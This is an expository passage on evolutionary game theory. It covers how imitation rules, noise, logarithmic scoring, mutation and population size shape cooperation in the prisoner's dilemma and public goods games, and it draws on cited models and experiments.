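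Conformity has the opposite effect. If revisers meet three people and consider the strategy most of them use, they consider a common strategy with a probability higher than its share of the population. The table compares the three ways of choosing which strategy to consider, with the same payoffs and the same chance of copying the chosen strategy.

| Whom a reviser considers | dx/dt divided by x(1 − x) | Outcome |
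|---|---|---|
| One random person | −1 | Cooperators vanish |
| Someone different, with up to two attempts | 8 − 16x − 6x² | 43% cooperators |
| The majority among three people | −10 + 14x + 8x² | Cooperators take over from above 54%, defectors from below |

The donation game can produce dominance, coexistence or bistability, depending only on how people pick the person they might copy. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd found in the 1980s that a conformist bias can preserve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

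The advantage of being rare has limits. Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that when payoffs are constant and revisers make up to m attempts to find someone using a different strategy, the worse strategy survives if it earns more than 1/m of what the better one earns. With two attempts, a strategy that earns two thirds as much keeps a fifth of the population, and one that earns 80 percent as much keeps a third. The background payoff B matters for the same reason. In the example above, lowering B from 10 to 3 reduces the cooperators' share from 43 to 27 percent, and at B = 2 they die out because a rare cooperator then earns only half as much as a defector.

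These results also depend on revisers considering the other person's payoff but not their own, so they sometimes copy someone who is doing worse than they are. If they switched only to strategies that earned more than their own, no defector would ever become a cooperator, and the second attempt would make no difference. Mertikopoulos and Viossat acknowledge that ignoring one's own payoff is a debatable property of the rule. It also allows the population to settle at a state that is not a Nash equilibrium, where people switch in both directions at equal rates.

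### Dominated strategies in games that cycle

Strictly dominated strategies can survive even when people always move towards higher payoffs, but only in games larger than the prisoner's dilemma. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, prove that this can happen under every learning rule that meets four conditions. Growth rates must vary continuously with payoffs and shares, and away from equilibrium they must be positively correlated with payoffs. The population may rest only at Nash equilibria, and an unused best reply must start to appear. The Smith and Brown-von Neumann-Nash rules meet all four conditions.

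For these two rules, the proof starts from a version of rock-scissors-paper in which a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it, so the population cycles forever. Hofbauer and Sandholm then add a fourth strategy, a twin of scissors with identical payoffs. Under the Smith rule, players sample all strategies equally often, so scissors and its twin attract equally many newcomers even if one has far fewer users. The rarer one therefore grows faster per head until their shares are equal, and at some points of the cycle each has more than a sixth of the population. Finally, they lower the twin's payoff by a small amount everywhere. Scissors now strictly dominates the twin, but the cycle barely changes, and the twin's share still repeatedly exceeds one sixth.

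Strictly dominated strategies can survive under these rules only if the population keeps cycling. If it settled down, it would do so at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody uses a strictly dominated strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the state of the population is a single number that moves along a line, so it cannot cycle, and these rules still lead to defection.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove a similar theorem for copying rules that compare payoffs and also favour rare or common strategies. In their four-strategy games, the dominated strategy can permanently make up nearly half of the population if the rule favours rare strategies, and nearly all of it if the rule favours common ones. Their theorem also relies on cycles. It disproves the general claim that imitation removes dominated strategies, but in the one-shot dilemma cooperators survive only under rules that let people copy a worse-paid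 strategy.

### Random shocks to growth

The replicator equation has no weather. In 1992 Drew Fudenberg and Christopher Harris added shocks that hit everyone using the same strategy at once, as a drought might hit all the animals that feed in one way. If Z_C is the number of cooperators and π_C their average payoff, then in their model

dZ_C = Z_C(π_C dt + σ_C dW_C),

where W_C is a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk with no tendency to rise or fall, and σ_C is the size of the cooperators' shocks. Defectors follow the same equation with their own payoff π_D, shocks of size σ_D and an independent random walk.

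Shocks of this kind reduce long-run growth even if they are zero on average. A population that grows by 50 percent in one year and shrinks by 50 percent in the next has an average yearly change of zero, but after the two years only 75 percent of it is left. In continuous time, the loss in the long-run growth rate is half the variance, σ²/2. The logarithm of the odds of cooperation, ln(x/(1 − x)), therefore changes in the donation game at an average rate of

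−c + (σ_D² − σ_C²)/2.

If this is negative, defectors take over with probability 1, and if it is positive, cooperators do. With equal shocks, the two variance penalties cancel and defectors win as usual. Imhof (2005), in *The Long-Run Behavior of the Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, gives the condition for any prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation takes over from every mixed start if

σ_D²/2 > σ_C²/2 + max(T − R, P − S).

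If half the difference in variance lies between T − R and P − S, neither strategy is sure to win. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, these limits are 2 and 1. If half the difference is 1.5, each strategy tends to increase when rare, and the mix of cooperators and defectors keeps fluctuating.

With noise, a strategy's long-run growth no longer depends only on its average payoff. This can overturn the usual result, but the noise may have to be large. With c = 1 and no shocks to cooperators, σ_D has to exceed about 1.41. At σ_D = 1.5, the shocks multiply or divide the number of defectors by about 4.5 in a typical time unit. Much less noise is needed under weak selection, because the cost has only a slight effect on growth. If the game's payoffs count for only 1 percent as much, σ_D = 0.15 is enough, which corresponds to typical swings of about 16 percent.

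Defectors lose in this model because their growth is riskier, and nothing in the dilemma itself implies that it should be. Imhof calls the victory of cooperators reasonable because everyone earns more when all cooperate than when all defect. That cannot be why cooperators win, since the benefit b does not appear in the condition for the donation game. A strategy that gave up c and helped nobody would take over just as surely if its numbers were steady enough. *Long-Run Analysis of the Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (2012) adds sudden jumps to the continuous shocks. The jumps add a term to Imhof's condition for extinction, so a dominated strategy may die out in cases the original condition does not settle.

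Noise can also enter through the payoffs that people see when they copy one another, as in the model of Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2014), in *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks*. Adding such shocks to the two-strategy replicator equation makes the log odds of cooperation in the donation game change at an average rate of

−c + (x − 1/2)σ²,

where σ² is the sum of the two strategies' variances. The noise helps whichever strategy is more common. Shocks shift the shares most when the population is evenly mixed and hardly at all when it is nearly uniform, so a population that has strayed close to one end tends to get stuck there.

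All-defection is therefore stable at any level of noise. All-cooperation is also stable if σ² is greater than 2c, even if both strategies have equally noisy payoffs. With c = 1 and σ² = 3, the average push changes from negative to positive at 83 percent cooperators. If the noise is low, cooperators die out. They also die out at any noise level if people copy based on payoffs added up over time, because the shocks largely cancel while the cost accumulates.

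### Logarithmic payoffs

Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, keep the replicator equation and remove the noise, but score strategies differently. Instead of weighting each payoff by the probability of meeting the corresponding opponent, they weight it by the logarithm of that probability. If y is the probability that the other player cooperates, and again b = 3 and c = 1, the scores at y = 0.6 are:

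| | Average payoff | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2(0.6) − 1(0.4) = 0.8 | 2 ln 0.6 − 1 ln 0.4 = −0.11 |
| Defect | 3(0.6) = 1.8 | 3 ln 0.6 = −1.53 |

Defection was ahead by 1 and is now behind by 1.43. Cooperation scores higher at every y between 0 and 1, because the logarithm of a probability is negative, so a larger payoff lowers the score. In the donation game, cooperation leads by −c ln(y(1 − y)), which is at least about 1.39c, so both players end up cooperating from any mixed start. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a strictly dominant strategy always dies out under this scoring in two-player games with any number of actions.

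The formula comes from treating the replicator equation as Bayesian learning, in which a player plans a move by weighing hypotheses about the opponent. Each of the player's actions stands for one hypothesis, and its payoffs are the numbers of moves that hypothesis predicts. A payoff of 3 against a cooperator predicts three cooperative moves, which has probability y³ and log probability 3 ln y. (Adding a constant to a column of the payoff table removes any negative counts without affecting the comparison.) Defection has the larger payoffs, so it predicts more moves and is the less probable hypothesis.

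The harmony game shows that the reversal does not depend on the value of cooperation. In this game, helping raises the helper's payoff by 1 instead of lowering it by 1. Cooperation is then best for each player and for both together, and the ordinary replicator equation leads to it. Under logarithmic scoring, cooperation trails defection by the same 1.43 at y = 0.6, and every mixed start leads to mutual defection. For this reason, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against treating the Bayesian version as the better standard of rationality.

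The result also depends on whether we count the different orders in which the moves can occur, as a hypothesis about totals should. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperation's lead is never less than 1.91, and counting the orders reduces it by 1.79, so the reversal holds. If 20 is added to every payoff, the correction grows to 1.98 and the reversal fails for some values of y. This addition doesn't change the dilemma, but it can change the result because the result depends on treating payoffs as counts of events, which is hard to justify for money or offspring.

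Using the logarithmic score changes the results less in games without a dominant strategy. Coordination games keep their two stable outcomes, but the boundary between them moves, in one example from 60 to 43 percent. Matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, could be used to test the theory on people. Cycles are expected under both scoring methods, but wide cycles take longer than narrow ones under average payoffs and equally long under the logarithmic score.

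### How people revise their strategies in experiments

The most direct test of these assumptions is to watch people revise their strategies. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, had 400 biology students play for money in 25 groups of 16. Each group was placed on a virtual four-by-four grid whose edges wrapped around, so each student had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, a student chose to cooperate or defect and played that move against all four neighbours. The neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups, and the computer reshuffled them every round in the other 10. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents and mutual defection 10, while a defector who met a cooperator got 40 cents and the cooperator got nothing. In units of ten cents, this is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff.

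About 70 percent cooperated in the first round in both kinds of group. Cooperation then declined, as the replicator equation predicts, but did not disappear.

At the start, 62 percent of choices in the groups with fixed neighbours were consistent with copying the best earner in the neighbourhood, oneself included. The share of other choices shrank by about 4 percent of its size each round. Many of these other choices could not have been imitation. Cooperators whose four neighbours had all cooperated switched to defection 28 percent of the time, and defectors whose four neighbours had all defected switched to cooperation 25 percent of the time. The estimate for defectors is based on 1,400 decisions, but the one for cooperators on only 45. If mutation occurred at these rates and payoffs had no influence, cooperation would stay at about 47 percent. *The future of theoretical evolutionary game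 theory* notes that theorists usually assume mutation to be rare.

Traulsen and colleagues reproduced the average level of cooperation with a simulation in which players either copy their best neighbour or choose at random. The chance of a random choice started at 76 percent and fell from round to round. Such frequent random choice explains lasting cooperation more simply than any of the models above, since it requires no lucky samples or unequal shocks.

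Students who had a neighbour with the other strategy were more likely to switch to it the better that neighbour had done. Fermi imitation fitted this pattern with a selection strength of 1.20. With payoffs in euros, that means a 77 percent chance of switching to a strategy that earned one euro more and a 23 percent chance if it earned one euro less. Traulsen and colleagues point out that selection this strong may be too strong for formulas derived for weak selection to apply.

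So people sometimes adopt a strategy that earns less than their own, as the rules that favour rare strategies require. Their response to payoffs is evidence against logarithmic scoring, under which cooperation would rise towards 100 percent in this game. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the students could see their neighbours' earnings, while the logarithmic model describes someone planning a move without that information.

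The data do not support simple conformity either. Even among students whose four neighbours had all cooperated, fewer than half cooperated in the next round. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the same experiment in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and found that the response also depended on a student's own last move, which a simple conformity rule ignores. When more of their neighbours had cooperated, students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again, but students who had just defected were less likely to cooperate.

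Grujić and colleagues also cast doubt on how much the students copied one another. Over the whole experiment, around 75 percent of choices matched the best earner's last move. But the best earner was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be imitating. To see how much agreement would arise without imitation, they kept every student's moves but assigned the neighbourhoods at random, 10,000 times. The actual match rate was only slightly higher than the random ones, although the difference was statistically significant.

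## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat, mutation and cycles

When the same two individuals play the prisoner's dilemma many times, each can respond to the other's past moves, which is impossible in a one-shot game. The simplest strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It became famous when Anatol Rapoport entered it in two computer tournaments run by Robert Axelrod (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007, *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*). It won both, against 13 and then 62 other entries.

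### Payoffs over ten rounds

In this example, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and after each round the pair plays another with probability 0.9, so the average game lasts n = 10 rounds. The end has to be uncertain because if players knew which round was the last, a strategy that defected only in that round would do better than tit-for-tat. The table gives the average total payoff for the player on the left.

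| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | nR = 30 | nS = 0 | nR = 30 |
| Always defect | nT = 50 | nP = 10 | T + (n − 1)P = 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | nR = 30 | S + (n − 1)P = 9 | nR = 30 |

Defection is no longer strictly dominant, because a defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gets 5 in the first round and only 1 in each later round.

Suppose that a population contains only defectors and tit-for-tat players. Tit-for-tat earns 16 more than defection against a tit-for-tat player and 1 less against a defector, so the game is bistable. If q is the share of tit-for-tat players, the payoff gap is 16q − (1 − q), which is zero at q = 1/17. Tit-for-tat takes over if it starts with more than about 6 percent of the population and dies out if it starts with less. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability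 in finite populations*, give payoffs for any number of rounds, which put the threshold at

q* = (P − S) / [n(R − P) − (T − 2P + S)].

With these four payoffs, the threshold is 1/3 for three rounds, 1/17 for ten and 1/197 for a hundred. With two rounds or fewer, tit-for-tat can't win. In a large, well-mixed population, the threshold is the same under any update rule that favours whichever of the two strategies earns more.

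### All three strategies together

Suppose the population also includes unconditional cooperators, with share x, and defectors have share y. Each possible population is then a point in a triangle whose corners are the three pure populations. Along the side between always cooperate and always defect, defectors take over. Along the side between always defect and tit-for-tat, the population moves away from the point at 1/17. Along the side between tit-for-tat and always cooperate, there are no defectors. Everyone cooperates in every round and earns 30, so every mixture is a rest point.

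A few defectors entering such a mixture earn 14q + 50(1 − q), which is less than 30 if q is above 5/9. That part of the line is stable in the sense that defectors die out, although the population need not return to exactly the same mixture. Below 5/9, defectors spread at first but don't necessarily win, because tit-for-tat earns 9 from each defector while an unconditional cooperator earns nothing. The spread of defectors therefore raises the ratio of tit-for-tat players to unconditional cooperators, which can stop defectors from spreading further and make them die out.

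The boundary between a temporary outbreak and a permanent one turns out to be a straight line, y = 16q − 2x. To check this, let X = x/q and Y = y/q be the numbers of unconditional cooperators and defectors per tit-for-tat player. The payoff differences give

dX/dt = −9yX and dY/dt = Y(20x + y − 16q).

On the line Y = 16 − 2X, the second expression equals 18xY, which is also the rate at which 16 − 2X changes. A population on the line therefore stays on it, so no population can cross it. The line runs from the threshold at q = 1/17 to the point on the cooperative side where q = 1/9.

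| Tit-for-tat share when a few defectors arrive | What happens to the defectors | Tit-for-tat share in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | They die out at once | 70% |
| 40% | They reach 21%, then die out | 74% |
| 15% | They reach 89%, then die out | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | They take over | 0% |

In an infinite population without mutation, a mixture on the line of rest points stays where it is. In a finite population, chance differences in reproduction move it along the line. This is called neutral drift, because the two strategies have equal payoffs and selection favors neither. If the population starts with only tit-for-tat, drift can reduce that strategy's share below 5/9 and then below 1/9, at which point the next defectors to arrive take over.

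Defectors can therefore protect cooperation if they arrive often. They then appear before the population has drifted far from tit-for-tat, while enough tit-for-tat players remain for cooperation to recover, and each failed invasion moves the population back towards tit-for-tat.

### A cost for using tit-for-tat

The line of rest points exists only because tit-for-tat and always cooperate earn the same when there are no defectors. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2014), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, examine what happens when this tie breaks. They use the same four payoffs but average them over an endless game, so the first round no longer counts. Tit-for-tat and always defect then earn the same against a defector, and even a few tit-for-tat players can spread among defectors. Almost every mixed population ends up with everyone cooperating.

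Toupo and colleagues then subtract a complexity cost κ from tit-for-tat's payoff in each round, for the effort of keeping track of the other player. For any positive κ, however small, the line of rest points becomes a path along which the population moves from tit-for-tat to always cooperate. Defectors then invade and take over in the long run.

For κ below 2/3, there is still one rest point with all three strategies present. At this point, defectors make up κ of the population, tit-for-tat 1/2 − κ/4 and unconditional cooperators 1/2 − 3κ/4. With κ = 0.1, these shares are 10, 47.5 and 42.5 percent. The point is unstable, and a population that starts near it spirals outwards until defectors win. A general theorem rules out limit cycles (isolated closed loops that attract nearby populations) for any pairwise game with three strategies under the replicator equation.

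### Mistakes in play

Mistakes also break the tie. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they alternate between cooperation and defection until another mistake interrupts them. Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017), in *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat*, work out the average payoffs in an endless donation game in which every move goes wrong with probability e. For any positive e, two tit-for-tat players earn (b − c)/2 per round, half of what they would earn without errors. With b = 3, c = 1 and very rare errors, the payoffs per round are:

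| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Always defect | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Unconditional cooperators now do better than tit-for-tat players against tit-for-tat, because they forgive mistakes. At one rest point, each strategy makes up a third of the population and everyone earns 1. More generally, tit-for-tat players make up about c/b of the population at this point, and the other two strategies split the rest equally.

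Under the replicator equation, populations near this point circle it without coming closer or moving away. Unconditional cooperators earn more than defectors when tit-for-tat's share of the population exceeds c/b, and less when it is below c/b. A population of defectors is still stable, but only just, since tit-for-tat can spread in it from a share of about 1 percent when one move in a hundred goes wrong. The balance between unconditional cooperators and defectors comes from the replicator equation, and Baek and colleagues did not find it with the Moran process.

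### The replicator-mutator equation

With mutation, some offspring or imitators end up with a different strategy from the one they would have inherited or copied. Let Qⱼᵢ be the probability that a new user of strategy j turns into a user of i. The replicator-mutator equation is

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼfⱼQⱼᵢ − xᵢm,

where the sum runs over all strategies, including i itself. New users of strategy j appear at rate xⱼfⱼ, and a fraction Qⱼᵢ of them go to i. If nobody mutates, Qᵢᵢ = 1 and the ordinary replicator equation returns.

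Payoffs act as birth rates here, so adding the same constant to all of them now affects the dynamics. Selection between strategies stays the same, but there are more births and so more mutants. The mutation rates at which a particular outcome occurs therefore apply only to a particular scale of payoffs.

Toupo and colleagues first allow only one kind of mutation, in which a fraction μ of new tit-for-tat players become unconditional cooperators. If tit-for-tat has no complexity cost, mixed populations can settle at a steady state. At μ = 0.01, this state has 6 percent defectors, 48 percent tit-for-tat players and 46 percent unconditional cooperators. Adding a complexity cost can turn the steady state into a limit cycle, in which tit-for-tat players replace defectors, unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tat players, and defectors replace unconditional cooperators.

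According to the formulas for this case, when μ = 0.05 and κ is below about 0.05, the population reaches either a steady mixture or pure defection, depending on where it starts. Above that value of κ, the mixture is unstable, and the population either cycles or reaches pure defection. At a still higher κ, which Toupo and colleagues located numerically for each mutation rate, the cycle disappears and only defection remains. The rest point with all three strategies vanishes when κ reaches 0.33. With κ close to zero, it vanishes at μ = 0.14.

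Toupo and colleagues found limit cycles for each of the six possible one-way mutations, and also when every strategy mutates to each of the others with probability μ. In all these cases, the cycles exist for arbitrarily small μ and κ if the two are in a suitable proportion. They conjecture that the same holds for any pattern of mutation but have not proved it. In an example where defectors mutate into unconditional cooperators, with μ = 0.08 and κ = 0.04, defectors are nearly absent for most of the cycle and appear in brief spikes.

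Xu and Wang (2017), in *Landscape and flux for quantifying global stability and dynamics of game theory*, hold μ at 0.006 for all mutations and raise the cost step by step:

| Cost of tit-for-tat | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| κ = 0.1 | Steady mixture: about 11% defectors, 50% tit-for-tat, 39% unconditional cooperators |
| κ = 0.2 | Limit cycle |
| Higher | Limit cycle or mostly defectors, depending on the start |
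| Higher still | Mostly defectors |

At the two lower costs, cooperation returns even after defectors have almost taken over. Mutation keeps introducing tit-for-tat players, and when the game is endless and the cost is low, very few of them are enough to start a recovery.

In the model with mistakes, a little mutation turns the circling into an inward spiral, so the population settles near the balanced mixture. If c is less than about a third of b, mutation also shifts that mixture towards unconditional cooperators and away from defectors. Baek and colleagues checked a grid of starting points with e = 0.01 and μ = 0.0001. All of them led to the mixture for c/b up to about 0.8, but at higher ratios some led to a population of almost all defectors.

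### The one-third law

The 1/17 threshold does not explain how tit-for-tat could become common enough to spread in a large population of defectors. In a finite population, chance can carry it past the threshold. Nowak and colleagues found that, in a large population under weak selection, a single tit-for-tat player has a fixation probability above the neutral value 1/Z if the threshold is below 1/3. This one-third law applies to any bistable game with two strategies.

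It follows from the formula φ₁ = 1/(1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + …), in which γᵢ is the chance of a fall in the newcomers' number divided by the chance of a rise. Under weak selection γᵢ is approximately 1 − wGᵢ, where Gᵢ is the newcomers' payoff advantage when there are i of them. Since γᵢ appears in Z − i of the products, φ₁ exceeds 1/Z if

(Z − 1)G₁ + (Z − 2)G₂ + … + G_(Z−1) > 0.

The early stages of an invasion get the most weight because every successful invasion passes through them and most failed ones end there. With these weights, the average share of newcomers is 1/3. The payoff advantage changes linearly with the share, so the weighted sum is positive if the newcomers have the higher payoff when they make up a third of a large population. Traulsen and Hauert explain that, during an invasion, a newcomer meets its own type in a third of its encounters on average.

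With ten rounds, tit-for-tat's advantage at q = 1/3 is 16/3 − 2/3, or about 4.7, so selection favours its replacing defection. In small populations, the exact condition for this ten-round game requires at least four individuals. With only three, the game has to last more than 10.5 rounds on average, because helping a competitor is a serious disadvantage when there are so few. In large populations, more than three rounds are enough, because the threshold is then below 1/3.

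The law says nothing about strong selection. For a population of Z = 100 with Fermi imitation and ten rounds, the fixation probabilities are:

| Strength of selection w | Fixation probability of one tit-for-tat player | Relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.012 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.044 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.4 |

Tit-for-tat players earn less than defectors until there are eight of them. Moderate selection barely hinders them below that number and helps them greatly above it, but strong selection usually eliminates them before they reach it. Increasing the population size has a similar effect to strengthening selection. With Z = 10,000 and w = 0.1, tit-for-tat needs about 590 players before it earns more than defection, and a single player's chance of fixation is below 10⁻¹⁵. Traulsen and Hauert give the condition for weak selection as wZ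 being much smaller than 1. When wZ is much larger than 1, the replicator equation's prediction holds again, and a rare strategy below its threshold almost never takes over.

The law also assumes a constant population size. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that no similar rule may hold when the size fluctuates.

### Rare mutations and the time spent near tit-for-tat

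If mutations are very rare, fixation probabilities for pairs of strategies can also describe the long-run behaviour of a population with three or more strategies. Each mutant then takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so nearly everyone uses the same strategy nearly all the time. The rare-mutation method treats the population as jumping between states in which everyone uses the same strategy. The rate of each jump is proportional to the fixation probability of a single mutant, and the rates determine the long-run share of time the population spends in each state. Fudenberg and Imhof (2008) study these shares for a broad class of imitation processes that includes the Moran process.

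In the ten-round game with Z = 100, w = 0.1 and no complexity cost, a single tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.044. A single unconditional cooperator takes over a tit-for-tat population by drift with probability 0.01. A single defector takes over a population of unconditional cooperators with probability 0.87. Jumps in the opposite direction are much rarer, apart from drift back to tit-for-tat. The population therefore cycles, and it stays longest at tit-for-tat, the state it is least likely to leave. The table shows the share of time spent at each strategy, with and without a complexity cost of 0.1 per round.

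| Cost per round | w | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 26% | 70% | 4% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 18% | 81% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 41% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 85% | 13% | 1% |

With a complexity cost, always defect is the only strict Nash equilibrium, and the replicator equation leads to it. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) found in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* that finite populations with this cost nevertheless cycle through all three strategies, and that the time average can be concentrated entirely on tit-for-tat. The population in the third row of the table also spends more than half its time in a state that the replicator equation rules out as an end point. But the last row shows that this depends on the strength of selection. Stronger selection makes it harder for tit-for-tat to get started among defectors and easier for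 unconditional cooperators to replace it.

In the rare-mutation limit, a second mutant should seldom appear while the first is spreading. A neutral mutant that eventually takes over a population of Z = 100 in the Moran process needs an average of Z(Z − 1) = 9,900 births, so mutations should occur much less often than once in 9,900 births. People experiment far more often. In the grid experiment with biology students, about a quarter of players whose neighbours all made the same move as they did switched anyway. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) notes that assuming rare mutations makes simulations many orders of magnitude faster, and reports that intermediate mutation rates raise cooperation. Results from the rare-mutation limit may therefore understate cooperation.

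The outcome also depends on the update rule. *Markov Chains of Evolutionary Games with a Small Number of Players* (Kehagias, 2025) models up to 60 players using the three strategies in games of 1,000 rounds, without mutation. If a randomly chosen player always copies the highest earner's strategy, the population ends up uniform. While defectors are present, tit-for-tat is the best strategy only if its users outnumber unconditional cooperators by at least two. Under several other rules, a population of 15 can also get stuck in many mixed states. But those rules compare the summed payoffs of all users of each strategy, so a strategy can look successful merely because it is common.

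### Which strategies the population can choose from

Imhof and colleagues showed in 2007 that tit-for-tat's success depends on which other strategies are present. They studied endless donation games with occasional mistakes, using the rare-mutation method in large populations, and included win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and switches after P or S. When two win-stay, lose-shift players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The strategy also exploits unconditional cooperators, so they can't drift into the population as they do with tit-for-tat. However, it is vulnerable to defectors because it cooperates with them every second round.

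| Available strategies | Where the population spends its time |
|---|---|
| Always defect, tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat, whenever b > c |
| Always defect, tit-for-tat, always cooperate | Always defect |
| Always defect, win-stay lose-shift, with or without always cooperate | Win-stay, lose-shift if b > 3c and selection is weak enough; always defect if b < 3c |
| All four | Win-stay, lose-shift if b > 2c; always defect if b < 2c |

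The second row has the same three strategies as the 2005 model but the opposite outcome. Mistakes halve what tit-for-tat players earn from one another, so unconditional cooperators easily replace them, and defectors then replace the cooperators. Once defectors have taken over a large population, a single tit-for-tat player has almost no chance of replacing them.

The thresholds in the other rows come from comparing payoffs. Win-stay, lose-shift earns b − c against itself and −c/2 against a defector, while a defector earns b/2 against win-stay, lose-shift and 0 against another defector. Win-stay, lose-shift can take over a population of defectors directly only if it is risk-dominant, which requires b − c − c/2 > b/2, or b > 3c. When tit-for-tat is available, it can invade the defectors first and then give way to win-stay, lose-shift. Win-stay, lose-shift then only has to resist defectors once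 it is common, so b − c > b/2, or b > 2c, is enough. Imhof and colleagues call tit-for-tat a catalyst because it makes cooperation easier to reach, but the population doesn't stay with it.

Adding a fifth strategy, generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections, can change the outcome again. Imhof and colleagues calculated its effect for a population of 10,000 with c = 1. At b = 1.5, with only the original four strategies, the population plays always defect 97 percent of the time. Adding a version of generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten reduces this to 36 percent, and the population plays generous tit-for-tat 63 percent of the time. If the version forgives one in three instead, the population plays it only 4 percent of the time. At b = 3, the population plays win-stay, lose-shift practically all the time in every case.

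Neither the replicator equation nor the rare-mutation method determines which strategies to include in the model. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes three principles for choosing them, the first of which is that the set should be unbiased and its members computationally equivalent. The usual three strategies don't cover even the simple ones that depend only on the other player's last move and never randomise. They omit anti-tit-for-tat, which cooperates only after the other player has defected. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* includes anti-tit-for-tat and finds that it can invade a population of unconditional cooperators, as always defect can.

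Besides a list of strategies, a model needs assumptions about which strategies can mutate into which. Most models make every mutation equally likely, but García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found that reasonable alternatives lead to less cooperation in the repeated game. This is compatible with the robust cycles that Toupo and colleagues found, because a cycle can exist under many patterns of mutation while the time the population spends near cooperation varies.

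When the set of strategies is open-ended, no strategy remains stable indefinitely. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes simulations in which populations keep moving between Nash equilibria with different levels of cooperation. These moves usually happen through indirect invasion, in which a mutant that does as well as the residents spreads by drift and is then exploited by a third strategy that could not have beaten the residents. For example, unconditional cooperators can replace tit-for-tat, which allows defectors to invade. In simulations by Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen, indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 percent of the transitions in populations above 500 and up to 100 percent in populations of 1,000.

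## The compulsory public goods game: thresholds and mixtures

In the compulsory public goods game, as in the one-shot dilemma, the players are strangers. Everyone in a group of N must take part, and each member chooses only whether to contribute. *The Dynamics of Public Goods* (Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund, 2004) describes a typical laboratory version. Six strangers receive ten dollars each, and the experimenter triples whatever they put into a common pool and divides it equally among them. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the person who gave it. Many people still contribute at first, but contributions decline over repeated rounds.

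### Payoffs in randomly formed groups

Suppose that groups form at random in a very large population with a share x of cooperators. Each of a player's N − 1 co-players is then a cooperator with probability x, independently of the others, so the number of cooperators among them follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly j is

C(N − 1, j) xʲ(1 − x)^(N−1−j),

where C(N − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of N − 1. With N = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and x = 0.6, a player faces these possibilities:

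| Contributors among the other four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2.6% | 15.4% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 13.0% |
| Payoff from contributing | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Payoff from withholding | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Weighting the payoffs by the probabilities gives 1.04 for cooperators and 1.44 for defectors. In general, a player has (N − 1)x contributing co-players on average, and each of them adds rc/N to the player's payoff. A defector therefore earns g = rc(N − 1)x/N. A cooperator earns the same amount, plus rc/N back from the player's own contribution, minus c. The difference is

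f − g = −c(1 − r/N),

and the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = −c(1 − r/N)x(1 − x).

This is the equation for the donation game with c(1 − r/N) in place of c. From any mixed starting population, cooperators die out if r < N and take over if r > N. If r = N, every mixture is a rest point.

With N = 2, the public goods game is a donation game. Each contribution gives rc/2 to the other player at a net cost of c(1 − r/2). For r = 1.5 and c = 1, the benefit is 0.75 and the net cost 0.25, the same three-to-one ratio as in the running example (b = 3, c = 1). *Public goods games* (Hauert 2005) points out that cooperators disappear faster in larger groups. With r fixed at 1.5, cooperators fall from 90 to 10 percent of the population in 17.6 time units in groups of two and in 6.3 in groups of five, because each contributor gets back a smaller part of the contribution in the larger group.

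When r > N, cooperators earn less than defectors in every mixed group but more on average across all groups. With N = 5 and r = 6, each contribution returns 1.2 to every member, and cooperators earn 1 less than the defectors in their group. Yet at x = 0.6, cooperators earn 3.08 on average across all groups and defectors earn 2.88. This happens because a cooperator's group contains on average one more contributor than a defector's group, namely the cooperator. This reversal between groups and totals is an example of Simpson's paradox.

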